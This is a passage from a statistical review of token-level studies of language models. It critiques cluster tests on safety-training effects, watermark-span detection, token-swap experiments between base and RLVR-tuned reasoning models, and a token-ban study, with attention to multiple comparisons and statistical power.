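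Flipping whole curves preserves the correlation between neighbouring positions. Suppose the t-values at the first seven positions are 3.1, 2.6, 2.2, 1.4, 0.3, −0.5 and 2.1. The first three form a cluster with a sum of 7.9, and the seventh forms its own cluster with a sum of 2.1. If 18 of 999 random rounds contain a cluster of at least 7.9, the first cluster's p-value is 19/1,000, or 0.019. If 640 rounds contain a cluster of at least 2.1, the second cluster's p-value is 0.64. Comparing each cluster with the largest cluster from each round corrects for having searched all positions. The result generalises only to new prompts, because the test uses a single tuned model and a single placebo.

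A significant cluster over the first three tokens is evidence that safety training makes a difference somewhere in the response, but it does not establish that the difference is in those tokens. The null hypothesis is that there is no difference at any position, and the p-value applies to the cluster as a whole. The procedure does not control the error in the cluster's edges. In 2019, Jona Sassenhagen and Dejan Draschkow warned against using such a test to locate an effect, which was common in brain research.

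The edges in fact depend on the amount of data. Suppose the true differences at the first five positions are 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05 nats, with a standard deviation of 0.8 across prompts. Leaving chance variation aside, the t-values would be:

| Prompts | t-values at positions 1 to 5 | Last position in the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0, 3.8, 2.5, 1.3, 0.6 | 3 |
| 400 | 10.0, 7.5, 5.0, 2.5, 1.3 | 4 |
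| 1,600 | 20.0, 15.0, 10.0, 5.0, 2.5 | 5 |

The effect of training is the same in every row, so a depth of "three tokens" would depend on the number of prompts as much as on the model. A researcher has to define depth by the size of the effect, for instance as the position where the divergence has fallen to half its initial value. They can then resample the prompts to see how much that position varies. To claim that later tokens hardly change, they need an equivalence test against a minimum effect.

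### Searching for watermarked spans

Locating an effect within a text is much easier when its null is known. Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal*, look for passages that carry a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in a language model's choice of words. While the model writes, a secret key and the three preceding tokens give every candidate token a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1. The software favours tokens with high numbers in a way that leaves each token's overall probability unchanged. A detector with the key recomputes the number $R_t$ of every token in a text and adds up the scores:

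$$S = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln(1 - R_t)$$

In text without the watermark, the numbers are effectively random. For the basic version of the scheme, $S$ follows a gamma distribution with mean $T$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{T}$, so 400 unmarked tokens score about 400, give or take 20. Knowing this distribution gives an exact p-value without a placebo or shuffling. TextSeal uses two keys and gives more weight to tokens that were hard to predict, so it needs a close approximation to the gamma distribution.

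To find a marked passage inside a longer document, TextSeal tests windows of 50, 100, 200 and more tokens, each shifted by half its length. A document of 12,000 tokens has about 960 such windows, compared with 72 million possible pairs of start and end points. TextSeal multiplies the best window's p-value by the number of windows, and then by 3 because it also tests the whole document and combinations of several windows. A single window therefore needs a p-value of about 0.0000035 to be significant at the 0.01 level.

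Searching over windows detected 400 watermarked tokens in a document of 12,000, with a corrected p-value below 0.0001, whereas tests of the whole document stopped finding the watermark at around 4,000 tokens. When the same 400 tokens were split into five pieces, the pieces were too short to be significant after the correction. Sander and colleagues also ran the detector on a million unmarked Wikipedia passages, and the false positive rate never exceeded the nominal rate, but this check covered only the scores for whole passages, not the window search.

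The test's control of false positives does not extend to the exact edges of a passage. Once the test has established that a document contains a watermark, Sander and colleagues drop the correction for testing many windows and mark every token whose smoothed score passes a threshold. They treat these as separate steps, called detection and annotation. Studies of safety training could use the same distinction and the same correction. A 200-token response with a minimum window of 10 tokens would need only about 80 tests. These studies would need a different null distribution, however. The expected behavior of unmarked text can be calculated from the watermark key, but the shifts that ordinary further training produces at each position have to be measured.

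## Which tokens reinforcement learning changes in reasoning models

The studies of style and safety training mostly measured where a model's probabilities changed. In mathematical reasoning, researchers can also test whether a change affects accuracy, because a program can check the final answer. They replace some of one model's tokens with another model's choices and see whether the first model solves more problems.

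In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model writes several answers to each problem and a program checks which ones are correct. Training then makes the tokens in correct answers more likely and those in wrong answers less likely.

### Where the base and tuned models diverge

*Sparse but Critical* compares Alibaba's base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by RLVR, SimpleRL and DAPO. SimpleRL's training penalised divergence from the base model. DAPO's had no such penalty and let a token's probability rise further in each update. The reference texts are the tuned models' own answers to problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition with 30 problems a year.

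On the 2024 problems, the Jensen-Shannon divergence was near zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL. Average divergence was highest at the start of a response, fell through the middle and rose slightly at the end, where the model formats its answer and stops. But individual responses had high values scattered throughout.

Even at positions with a JS divergence above 0.1, the tuned model's top token was also the base model's top token about 30% of the time. It was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL. Most of these positions would therefore be unshifted or marginal under Lin and colleagues' categories. This may be why only 0.2% of positions were shifted in the later GRPO comparison, despite a clear gain in accuracy.

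The word "the" was among the most frequent tokens at high-divergence positions, although divergence was low in the great majority of its uses. Like the comma in the enrichment example, it may rank high only because it is common. However, averaging over all uses of "the" would hide the few places where the distribution changed a lot. The Qwen team concludes that a token's context matters more than its identity.

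Supervised fine-tuning changed many more positions than RLVR did, and the team infers that sparse change is not a general result of fine-tuning. However, the supervised model made five passes through 42,000 examples written by another model. Supervised fine-tuning also changed the weights of Qwen2.5-32B 2.4 times as much as RLVR did, and those of a smaller model almost seven times as much. The denser changes could therefore reflect the amount of training as well as the type. A fairer comparison would stop supervised fine-tuning once the weights had moved as far as they did in RLVR.

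### What a divergence of 0.1 means

*Sparse but Critical* separates high from low JS divergence at 0.1 but gives no reason for choosing that cutoff. Only a large change in probabilities reaches it. For example, if the base model gives two tokens a probability of 50% each, training has to raise one of them to 90% to produce a divergence of 0.10.

The token-swapping experiments use different cutoffs, which are 0.03 to 0.1 for the Qwen models and 0.002 and 0.02 for Mistral-Small-24B. In the same two-token example, a divergence of 0.03 corresponds to a rise from 50% to about 74%, and 0.002 to a rise from 50% to about 56%. None of these cutoffs is based on a noise floor, such as the divergence between two RLVR runs with different seeds.

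The measured divergence also depends on top-p truncation, where the team uses p = 0.7 by default. The table shows two invented positions. At the first, a second token has all the remaining probability. At the other, the base model's second token has a probability of 20%.

| Top token's probability, base | Top token's probability, tuned | JS, all tokens | JS, after truncation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | 0.999 | 0.105 | 0 |
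| 0.69 | 0.71 | below 0.001 | 0.085 |

Truncation reverses the ranking of the two positions. The truncated values describe what the models will write, because the models also generate text with this setting. At the first position, both models always write the top token. At the second, the base model writes its second-most-likely token 22% of the time and the tuned model never does. But these values measure the combined effect of the training and the sampling setting.

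### Swapping tokens between the models

To test whether the high-divergence positions matter, the team let the two models write a response together:

1. Both models calculate their next-token distributions after the same prefix.
2. If the JS divergence is at or below the cutoff, the base model draws the next token. If it is above the cutoff, the tuned model draws it.
3. The software adds the token to the prefix and repeats the process.
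4. After a fixed number of swaps, the base model finishes the response alone, and a program checks the answer.

In the reverse experiment, the tuned model generates the response, except that the base model supplies the tokens at the high-divergence positions. The team repeated both experiments with different numbers of swaps, using 32 responses per problem, and reported roughly how many swaps it took to reach the other model's accuracy.

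| Problems | Training | Main writer | Tokens replaced per response | Accuracy without swaps | Accuracy with swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | Base | 38 (3.86%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | Tuned | 29 (5%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | Base | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | Tuned | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |
| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | Base | 13 (1.53%) | 5.3% | over 14% |
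| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | Tuned | 31 (4.73%) | 12.7% | under 4% |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO | Base | 230 (6.47%) | 5% | over 33% |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO | Tuned | 181 (9.89%) | 32% | under 4.5% |

These counts leave out swaps in which both models drew the same token. With those swaps included, the 38 tokens in the first row become 75 and the 280 for DAPO become 410. Even the smaller counts can include differences that training did not cause, because at a position with several likely tokens, a second draw from the same model would often produce a different token.

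The gains are large given that only 7.8% of tokens are replaced, but this still amounts to 280 replacements per response. These figures imply responses of about 3,600 tokens.

Accuracy rose gradually with the number of swaps, so the gain seems to come from many positions. But the swaps always start at the beginning of the response, so making more of them also means reaching later positions. Choosing the same number of swaps at random from all the high-divergence positions would separate the effect of the number of swaps from the effect of their position.

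The tokens and their replacements often looked interchangeable to a human reader, but the responses reached different results. A list of the swaps is therefore unlikely to explain why they worked.

### How much of the result is automatic

If the cutoff were zero, the tuned model would draw the token wherever the two models differed at all, and the mixed responses would have exactly the tuned model's distribution. *Sparse but Critical* proves a more general limit for a cutoff ε on the KL divergence:

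$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{mixed}\,\|\,\text{tuned}) \le \varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}[N_0]$$

Here $N_0$ is the number of positions without a swap. With a cutoff of 0.03 and 950 such positions, the limit is 28.5 nats, which is too loose to predict accuracy. But the limit approaches zero as the cutoff does, so enough swaps must recover the tuned model's accuracy, and the finding is how few are needed.

*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a version of the result that its method guarantees. It uses greedy decoding and inserts the tuned model's top token wherever the two models disagree, which happens at 1–4% of positions. Every token in the output is then the tuned model's top token, so the mixed model gives the same responses as the tuned model and has exactly the same accuracy. The matching accuracy therefore adds no information beyond the low rate of disagreement.

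*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) avoids this problem because its mixed model does not simply reproduce the tuned model's responses. It tested Qwen3-4B-Base on 120 AIME problems and used the tuned model's token only at the positions, about 4% of the total, where the two models' top tokens differed. This recovered 90.5% of the tuned model's gain in single-attempt accuracy.

With 256 attempts per problem, the mixed model also solved more of the problems at least once than the tuned model did, 67.5% compared with 61.4%. A mixture of whole responses from the two models, with the same single-attempt accuracy, solved 61.45%. This suggests that RLVR also made the responses less varied through changes at the other 96% of positions, which a count of changed top tokens would miss because the top token there stayed the same.

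### Random, uncertain and mismatched tokens

The swap experiments need a control that replaces the same number of tokens without targeting high-divergence positions. The appendix of *Sparse but Critical* includes one for DAPO on AIME 2024. Accuracy rose much more slowly when the tuned model's tokens were inserted at random positions than with targeted swaps. This control is weak because the two models nearly agree at most positions, so a swap there changes little. If a tenth of positions had high divergence, only about 41 of 410 random swaps would fall on one.

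*On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (Huang, Meng and colleagues, 2026), from the same Qwen team, adds a harder test by comparing high-divergence positions with those where the base model is uncertain. In three pairs of base and tuned models, the researchers inserted the tuned model's tokens at positions chosen by the base model's uncertainty, by KL divergence or at random. Choosing by uncertainty worked better than choosing at random and eventually matched the tuned model's accuracy, but it needed more replacements than choosing by divergence. So the high-divergence positions are not simply those where the base model was uncertain, though the two groups evidently overlap.

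*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* instead kept the positions where the base and tuned models disagreed, but inserted a random token from the base model's top 20 at each one. Accuracy was no better than the base model's and often worse, which shows that the choice of token matters as well as the position. But the twentieth most likely token is often nonsense, and the tuned model's choice is usually among the base model's top three, so a random choice among those three would be a fairer control.

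Replacing the base model's tokens gives stronger evidence than the reverse experiment, because very few disruptions could triple a model's accuracy. Almost any disruption can make a model fail at mathematics, as the random tokens did at these same positions.

None of these controls tests whether the content of the rewards matters. Testing this would require inserting tokens from a placebo model, such as one trained with random rewards.

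### Using the sign of the change

Huang and colleagues argue that the direction of a change is more informative than its size. They measure how much the log-probability of the drawn token differs between the base and tuned models. If the base model draws a token that training made less likely by more than a set amount, the tuned model draws again. This rule matched the tuned models' accuracy after replacing around 10% of tokens, fewer than the rules based on divergence or uncertainty needed.

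Part of the signed rule's advantage may come from making fewer replacements. Suppose the base model gives tokens A and B a probability of 50% each, and the tuned model gives A 95% and B 5%. A divergence rule always samples from the tuned model here, even when the base model has already chosen A. The signed rule does so only when the base model chooses B, so it makes half as many replacements.

The two rules also produce different text. Under the divergence rule, A appears 95% of the time, as in the tuned model. Under the signed rule, A appears whenever the base model draws it and in 95% of the redraws, for a total of 50% + 0.5 × 95% = 97.5%. The signed rule therefore produces A slightly more often than the tuned model would, which could also reduce the number of replacements it needs.

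Huang and colleagues offer a second argument for the signed measure. The measure's histogram has a positive tail on the tuned model's text and a negative tail on the base model's text, while the histograms of divergence and entropy look almost the same on both. But this contrast is nearly guaranteed, because the sign of the average difference depends on which model wrote the text.

Their appendix shows how uncertain the number of replacements is. These are the results for one pair of models on AIME 2024, where the tuned model scored 46.15%:

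| Tokens replaced | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 9.5% | 43.65% |
| 10.1% | 43.33% |
| 10.8% | 46.15% |
| 11.6% | 44.90% |
| 12.7% | 42.81% |

The published curve ends at 10.8%, where the two accuracies match exactly. Replacing more tokens lowered the score by more than three points, which is hard to explain except as noise. Picking the point where a noisy curve first reaches the target accuracy underestimates how many replacements are needed, which is another case of the winner's curse. The ranking of the three rules is more credible than any single percentage because it was the same for all three pairs of models.

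### Thirty problems are not 960 cases

Drawing 32 responses to each of 30 problems gives 960 responses, but they are far from independent. Huang and colleagues found that accuracy on some problems stayed at zero no matter how many tokens they replaced. Drawing another 32 responses to such a problem would provide almost no information about other problems.

Assuming that half of the variance in correctness comes from differences between problems, the design effect is 1 + 31 × 0.5 = 16.5, so the 960 responses give about as much information as 58 independent ones.

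*Sparse but Critical* reports that on AIME 2025 the base model with 13 swapped tokens scored over 14%, compared with 12.7% for the SimpleRL model. The paper suggests that a mixed model can sometimes outperform the tuned one. The 1.3-point difference is about 12 of the 960 responses, so a single problem could account for all of it.

With the same assumption about variance, and considering only these 30 problems, the standard error of the difference is about 1.1 points, which puts the difference 1.2 standard errors from zero (p = 0.24). Generalising to new problems also requires allowing the effect of the swaps to vary between problems. If that variation has a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error rises to 2.1 points and the difference is only 0.6 standard errors from zero. The team also tried many numbers of swaps on the same problems, which made a high score by chance more likely.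 So 14% against 12.7% is no evidence that the mixed model is better.

The same caution applies to the claim that reverse swaps can push accuracy below the base model's level. Part of the evidence is a result in which accuracy fell to under 4%, compared with 5.3% for the base model.

The main results are much better supported. If the gain from 8% to 25% on AIME 2024 had a standard deviation of 30 points across problems, its standard error would be 5.5 points, and the gain would be about three standard errors from zero. The gain for DAPO is twice as large. The experiment also gave similar results on problems from two different years and with two training methods.

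### Forking tokens

A competing account uses the model's uncertainty to identify the tokens that matter. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured it with entropy:

$$H = -\sum_v p(v) \log p(v)$$

Entropy is zero when the model gives one next token all the probability, and 0.69 nats when it splits the probability equally between two. Qwen3-8B generated more than a million tokens of mathematical reasoning, and about half had an entropy below 0.01. The tokens with the highest average entropy included "wait", "however", "thus" and "suppose". Wang, Yu and colleagues called high-entropy tokens forks because they seemed to determine which path the reasoning would take.

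Tokens counted as forks if their entropy exceeded 0.672. That cutoff was chosen so that 20% of the tokens would exceed it, so the statement that only a fifth of tokens are forks is true by definition.

They then ran DAPO on three base models, using only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch to update the weights. The 32-billion-parameter model averaged 70.7% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 66.6% when trained on all tokens. The 14-billion-parameter model averaged 64.4%, compared with 61.4%, and the 8-billion-parameter model's average hardly differed. Training on the other 80% of tokens worked much worse.

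This is useful evidence about training, but low-entropy tokens would change the model little because, at an entropy below 0.01, the model's most likely token has a probability of about 0.999, so its gradient is close to zero. The scores also lack an estimate of the variation between training runs, which reached 7.7 points in Kirouane and Petrocheilos's three runs.

In a similar experiment, the *Sparse but Critical* team gave more weight during training either to tokens whose distributions were changing a lot or to tokens whose distributions were changing little. Over three runs each, the first weighting averaged 45.05% on three benchmarks and the second 44.92%, compared with 42.48% for ordinary DAPO. Because opposite weightings gave practically the same gain, the experiment doesn't show that either group of tokens matters more, although the team took it as support for the idea that a few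 targeted tokens drive the improvement.

The tokens RLVR changes are not always those where the base model was uncertain. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, more than 86% of the highest-entropy positions were the same before and after RLVR, compared with the 20% expected by chance, and RLVR mostly changed the entropy of tokens that were already uncertain. *Sparse but Critical* found the same tendency for SimpleRL, but DAPO also changed many positions where the base model had been confident, which a search limited to high-entropy tokens would miss.

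Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, examined whether high-entropy tokens steer the reasoning. They collected phrases of three to five words from successful solutions, grouped those with similar meanings, and kept the 20% of groups that appeared in the most solutions. They classed the tokens in these phrases, such as "let's try a different approach", as planning tokens. Most planning tokens were among the 30% of tokens with the highest entropy, but fewer than 10% of those high-entropy tokens were planning tokens.

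The two results are compatible because planning tokens are rare. If 60% of planning tokens are in the top 30% by entropy, they are twice as common there as in the text as a whole, so high entropy is a weak sign of planning.

The 10% figure probably understates the share of high-entropy tokens that are real decisions, because the list contains only stock phrases that recur across many solutions. It leaves out choices specific to one problem, such as which variable to eliminate. Still, many high-entropy tokens probably involve only a choice of wording, so researchers should test whether a high-entropy token is a fork rather than assume it.

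### Testing positions together and one at a time

With enough data, a significance test will find a change in almost every token, including those that have no effect on the answer. Replacing tokens directly measures how the changes affect results, such as the percentage of problems solved. This is stronger evidence than a small p-value about which changes make a model better at reasoning.

The swap experiments test a set of positions together, not each one individually. If 5 of the 38 swaps in a response produced the whole gain and the other 33 did nothing, the results would look the same. Each swap also changes the prefix, and therefore which later positions qualify for a swap, so the effects of single tokens do not simply add up.

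Pang, Cao and Luo (2025), in *Reasoning Pattern Matters*, proposed a test for whether the token at an individual position affects the final answer. They observed that a model can be uncertain between "company" and "company's" without this affecting its conclusion. Their method tries several likely alternatives to the token at each of the highest-entropy positions in a response and lets the model finish the response multiple times. A position counts as a fork if at least one alternative changes the final answer often enough.

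This is the right kind of experiment, but it lacks a control. A model that samples its responses will sometimes change its answer even when no token is replaced. Suppose it does so 30% of the time, and that a position counts as a fork when more than 5 of 10 continuations give a different answer. A replacement that has no effect would then be counted as a fork 4.7% of the time. With three alternatives at each position, the chance of a false fork rises to 13.5%, so 20 positions where replacement has no effect would yield almost three false forks on average. Restarting the model from the original token would provide the control, and the results would then need a correction for the number of positions and alternatives tested.

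Such tests probably cannot detect small effects. In the SimpleRL experiment on AIME 2024, 38 swaps raised accuracy by about 17 points, an average of 0.45 points per swap. Detecting an effect of that size at one position, with 80% power and a significance threshold of 0.05, would take more than 100,000 responses with the swap and as many without it.

Some single tokens have much larger effects. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, forcing the base model to begin its response with "Alright" recovered 35% of the gain from RLVR. Researchers can test an effect that large with far fewer responses, and compare "Alright" with other opening words to see whether any conversational opening would work as well.

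## A test of 200 tokens in which none survived correction

The swap experiments on reasoning models replaced many tokens at once, so they could not show which ones mattered. *Cornerstones or Stumbling Blocks?* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 200 token types one at a time by preventing a model from writing each of them. None of the effects remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, a step missing from the best-known token-level studies.

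### Where the student keeps disagreeing with the teacher

Distillation trains a small model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. In the simplest version, the student learns from teacher-written text. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers and learns to match the teacher's next-token distribution at every position. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, explain that this avoids a mismatch between the fixed examples used in training and the prefixes the student generates itself. It also gives more detailed feedback than reinforcement learning. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, reinforcement learning feedback shows that the model's answer, "21", is wrong, but not where the model made the mistake.

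Jiang and colleagues used Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct as the teacher and Qwen3-4B-Instruct as the student. They trained the student on 20,000 of the teacher's mathematics solutions, then on its own answers to another 10,000 problems. They compared a student with its teacher instead of a tuned model with its base, but used the familiar measure of KL divergence, here of the student from the teacher on text that the student wrote.

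This divergence should shrink as training goes on. For some token types it hardly did, and Jiang and colleagues named them Rock Tokens. They first score each token type $v$ by

$$R(v) = \bar{\ell}_v \times \text{Freq}(v)$$

where $\bar{\ell}_v$ is the average divergence at its occurrences after training and $\text{Freq}(v)$ is the number of occurrences. The score is a total, so it favours common tokens, as the ranking behind PACT's safety tokens did.

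To reduce this problem, Jiang and colleagues added a filter. An occurrence counts only if its divergence was high both before and after on-policy training, and if the surrounding text resembles that of other high-divergence occurrences of the same token. The list still consists mostly of very common items, such as mathematical delimiters, line breaks, all ten digits and sentence openings like "So" and "Wait". Rock Tokens make up 18% of the text in the median response.

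The filter makes the persistence of Rock Tokens partly automatic, because occurrences whose divergence fell below the threshold no longer count. Between two checkpoints, the median divergence of Rock Tokens fell from 0.21 to 0.19, while that of rare tokens with high divergence fell from 2.02 to 0.85. Averages for rare tokens depend on few occurrences, so if the researchers picked those tokens for their high early values, some of the fall comes from the winner's curse and would have appeared without any training.

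### How stable is a list of 100?

To decide how many token types to include, Jiang and colleagues ranked them on 500 responses and again on subsets of 50 to 400 of those responses. They compared the top of each list using the Jaccard index, the number of items in both lists divided by the number in at least one. The average index was above 0.70 for lists of up to 100 token types and fell to about 0.57 for lists of 150 or more. Two lists of 100 with an index of 0.70 share 82 items.

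They weighed this stability against coverage, the share of the total divergence that the listed tokens account for. The top 50 tokens had an index of 0.81 and covered 49%. They chose the top 100, which covered about 60%.

The stability figures are too favourable because every subset is part of the full set. If the scores of 4,000 token types were pure noise with equal variance, the top 100 from 400 responses would still share about 58 items with the top 100 from all 500, a Jaccard index of 0.41. Two lists from separate responses would share two or three. The overlap expected from noise is smaller for smaller subsets, so it cannot by itself explain an average of 0.70, and the list is not just noise. But the index does not measure how many of the 100 would reappear on new problems.

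Haury, Gestraud and Vert (2011), in *The Influence of Feature Selection Methods on Accuracy, Stability and Interpretability*, studied this problem in lists of 100 genes for predicting whether breast cancer would spread. They compared lists from overlapping groups of patients, from separate halves of one dataset and from different datasets. Agreement between lists from separate halves was a good estimate of agreement between datasets, but agreement between lists from overlapping groups was not, and they warned that stability measured on overlapping groups can be misleading.

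Their results also support Witten and Tibshirani's point that a stable list can be wrong. One of their methods ranked genes by relative entropy (KL divergence). Its lists were more stable than random ones but predicted relapse no better (0.58 against 0.62, where guessing scores 0.5). The method repeatedly selected genes with low expression and a few extreme measurements, regardless of the patients' outcomes. Rock Tokens could likewise be stable because the same tokens are common in any set of mathematics solutions.

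Splitting the 500 responses in half would have tested stability better without requiring more data. The test would still have covered only one student from one training run.

### Banning one token type at a time

For the main experiment, Jiang and colleagues widened the pool to the top 200 token types. They banned one token type at a time, by setting its score to minus infinity at every step, and measured how the student's accuracy changed. They used MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and IFEval, a set of about 540 prompts with instructions that a program can check. Without a ban, the student scored 75.0% on MATH-500 and 75.2% on IFEval.

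Jiang and colleagues calculated p-values with a paired bootstrap. They drew problems at random from the test, with replacement, until they had as many as in the original, then recalculated the difference in accuracy on this new set. They repeated this 10,000 times. If the difference hardly ever reaches zero, the p-value is small. They called a token type a "Strong Pillar" if banning it lowered accuracy by at least one percentage point with a p-value below 0.05, and a "Strong Stumbling Block" if banning it raised accuracy by as much.

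| | MATH-500 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Strong Pillars | 7 | 3 |
| Strong Stumbling Blocks | 0 | 0 |
| Expected from 200 tests by chance | about 10 | about 10 |
| Smallest p-value | 0.0038 ("certain") | 0.0016 ("-like") |
| Bonferroni limit | 0.00025 | 0.00025 |
| Passing Benjamini-Hochberg at an FDR of 20% | 0 | 0 |

On both tests, fewer token types passed than would be expected by chance. The one-point minimum did little to keep out false positives, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge, because one point is about equal to the sampling error for a single token. A change already has to be about twice that large to reach a p-value of 0.05. Their definition also lets a token type qualify through a second test, which bans other candidates that occur near it. The corrections count only one test per token type, so they are, if anything, too lenient.

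Jiang and colleagues deserve credit for reporting all this. In their appendix they call the ten token types exploratory candidates and advise against reading them as independent discoveries. They are less careful in the main text, where they describe a small subset as "absolutely indispensable". Even in the appendix they interpret the listed tokens, arguing that Pillars are content words at points where the model makes a decision. The seven from MATH-500 are "certain", "Initialize", "strategic", "Do", "programs", "tech" and "arms". It's hard to see why "arms" would matter for solving mathematics problems, and chance is enough to explain such a list.

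More strangely, none of the seven is a digit, although all ten digits are among the 100 Rock Tokens and should therefore have been in the pool of 200. Qwen's tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, so a student that can't write "2" can't write 12 either. If a quarter of its correct answers contained a 2, banning that token would lower accuracy by about 19 points. Either the ban did not work as described or the pool was not the one described, and until it is known which, the 193 "neutral" verdicts are doubtful too. The digits could have served as a positive control, a case where the test must find an effect if it works.

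Even when a ban works, it mostly tests whether the model can find a substitute. A student that can't write "So" can write "Thus", and one that can't write "certain" may still have a separate token for "Certain". A token type can therefore be easy to replace even when the positions where it occurs matter to the solution.

### Ten losses and no gains

With no individual token type left, Jiang and colleagues turned to the direction of the effects. All ten significant changes were losses. If each were a chance result, they argue, it would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss, and the probability of ten in the same direction would be

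$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{10} = 0.002$$

The paper concludes that at least some Rock Tokens are necessary, though the test cannot identify which. The same calculation gives 0.03 when restricted to the six tokens that are also in the top 100.

The calculation treats the ten results as independent, but on each benchmark every ban is compared with the same unmodified student. If that student scored a little too high by chance, all 200 bans would look harmful. Clinical trials that test several drugs against one group of untreated patients have the same problem. According to *The use of complex clinical trials*, sharing a control group leaves the expected number of false positives unchanged but makes it more likely that two or more occur together. The formula in *Designs for adding a treatment arm to an ongoing clinical trial* gives a correlation of 0.5 between any two comparisons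 when all groups are the same size.

The next table shows how this can change the results for 200 bans that have no effect. It assumes that the baseline accuracy and the accuracy under each ban have the same random error.

| Error in the baseline, in standard deviations | Expected false losses | Expected false gains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 too high | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| 1 too high | 7.6 | 0.02 |
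| 1.5 too high | 20 | below 0.01 |

The baseline will be at least one standard deviation too high 16% of the time, which would produce a result much like the seven losses and no gains on MATH-500. A smaller error would explain the three losses on IFEval. If chance error in the baseline decides the direction on each benchmark, the ten losses provide about as much evidence as two coin tosses, which agree half the time.

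*Exact on Paper* (Rane, 2026) shows the risk of relying on a single comparison. Rane ran an undistilled Qwen3-4B-Instruct several times on the same 3,380 questions with unchanged settings. Between any two runs, 25 to 62 questions changed from right to wrong or the reverse. A check that estimated this variation from only one pair of runs then rejected a third run, although nothing had changed. Rane recommends at least three runs of the reference model. In the ban experiment, a baseline with nine times as many sampled answers as each ban would lower the correlation between comparisons from 0.5 to 0.1.

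Even with a better baseline, the test would not support the claim about Rock Tokens, because banning any common token may do some harm. The model has to use its second choice wherever the token would have appeared, which is unlikely to improve its answers. Ten losses and no gains might therefore be a real effect of banning common tokens without being evidence of persistent divergence.

Bans on Rock Tokens should be compared with bans on equally common tokens that are not Rock Tokens. Jiang and colleagues had already compiled a list of such tokens, including "triangle", "equation" and "find", but the 200 token types they banned were all Rock Token candidates. Testing 200 matched tokens against the same baseline would also address the problem of luck, since an error in the baseline would affect both groups. With seven significant losses among the Rock Tokens and none among the matched tokens,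 Fisher's exact test, which compares two proportions, would give a p-value of 0.015. One significant loss among the matched tokens would raise it to 0.07.

They did use matched controls in a separate training experiment. One student learned from every token, a second ignored the Rock Tokens and the text around them, and a third ignored random stretches of text with similar token frequencies and lengths. On 90 competition problems, the student that learned from every token did best, and the one that ignored random text did much worse than the one that ignored Rock Tokens. This suggests that Rock Tokens are less useful for training than other text but still have some use. Single training runs can differ widely, as Kirouane and Petrocheilos found with their three seeds, so the ranking would be more convincing with several runs per method.

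Jiang and colleagues also infer that a token type's role depends on the task, because none was a Pillar on both benchmarks. But if seven token types were drawn at random from 200, and three were drawn separately from the same 200, the expected overlap would be 7 × 3/200, or about 0.1, and there would be no overlap about 90% of the time.

### What 500 problems could have detected

None of the 200 token types survived correction, but the experiment may have been too small to detect any effects they had. The result therefore does not show that these token types are unimportant.

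When two versions of a model answer the same problems, the difference in accuracy comes only from the problems that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) show how the chance of detecting a difference depends on its size, the number of problems and how often the two models agree. For one popular test with 1,725 items, they estimated that researchers could reliably detect only improvements of at least 1.6 percentage points, but the improvements that papers claimed on that test averaged 0.6 points.

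If a share $d$ of $n$ problems is discordant, the standard error of the difference is approximately $\sqrt{d/n}$. Rane's experiments on MATH-500 give some idea of $d$: software settings that in theory have no effect on the output changed 4.5% to 6.5% of the graded answers, even under greedy decoding. Jiang and colleagues sampled answers at random, which adds discordance, but averaged over several answers per problem, which reduces the error. If $d$ is assumed to be 10%, the standard error with 500 problems is 1.4 points. A Bonferroni limit of 0.00025 corresponds to 3.66 standard errors, so a token type could pass only if banning it lowered accuracy by about 5 points or more.

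| Discordant problems | Standard error, points | Measured loss needed for p < 0.05 | Measured loss needed for Bonferroni | True loss with an 80% chance of passing Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.7 | 4.5 |
| 10% | 1.4 | 2.8 | 5.2 | 6.4 |
| 20% | 2.0 | 3.9 | 7.3 | 9.0 |

The first row fits Jiang and colleagues' remark that the sampling error is about one point. Even in that row, a ban would have to lower the score by almost four points to pass Bonferroni correction. Few single-word bans are likely to have that large an effect, since the model can choose a synonym. At 10% discordance, a ban whose true effect is a two-point drop has a 1% chance of passing Bonferroni and a 29% chance of getting a p-value below 0.05. The chance of getting below 0.05 on both of two such benchmarks is only about 8%, another reason why the lack of overlap means little.

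The number of problems needed follows from a formula that Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, uses to check whether leaderboards can distinguish the models they rank. For an 80% chance of detecting a loss $\delta$, it is

$$n = \frac{(z_\alpha + 0.84)^2\, d}{\delta^2}$$

where $z_\alpha$ is the number of standard errors that the significance limit requires. A two-point loss at 10% discordance needs about 2,000 problems for a single test and 5,100 with a Bonferroni correction for 200. In other words, the correction multiplies the cost by 2.6, while testing on only 500 problems is a serious limitation even without it.

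The bootstrap is probably adequate. In Kotawala's simulations with 500 problems, its false positive rate stayed within one percentage point of the intended 5%. However, a p-value near the limit of 0.00025 depends on only two or three of the 10,000 resamples, so checking it would require many more resamples.

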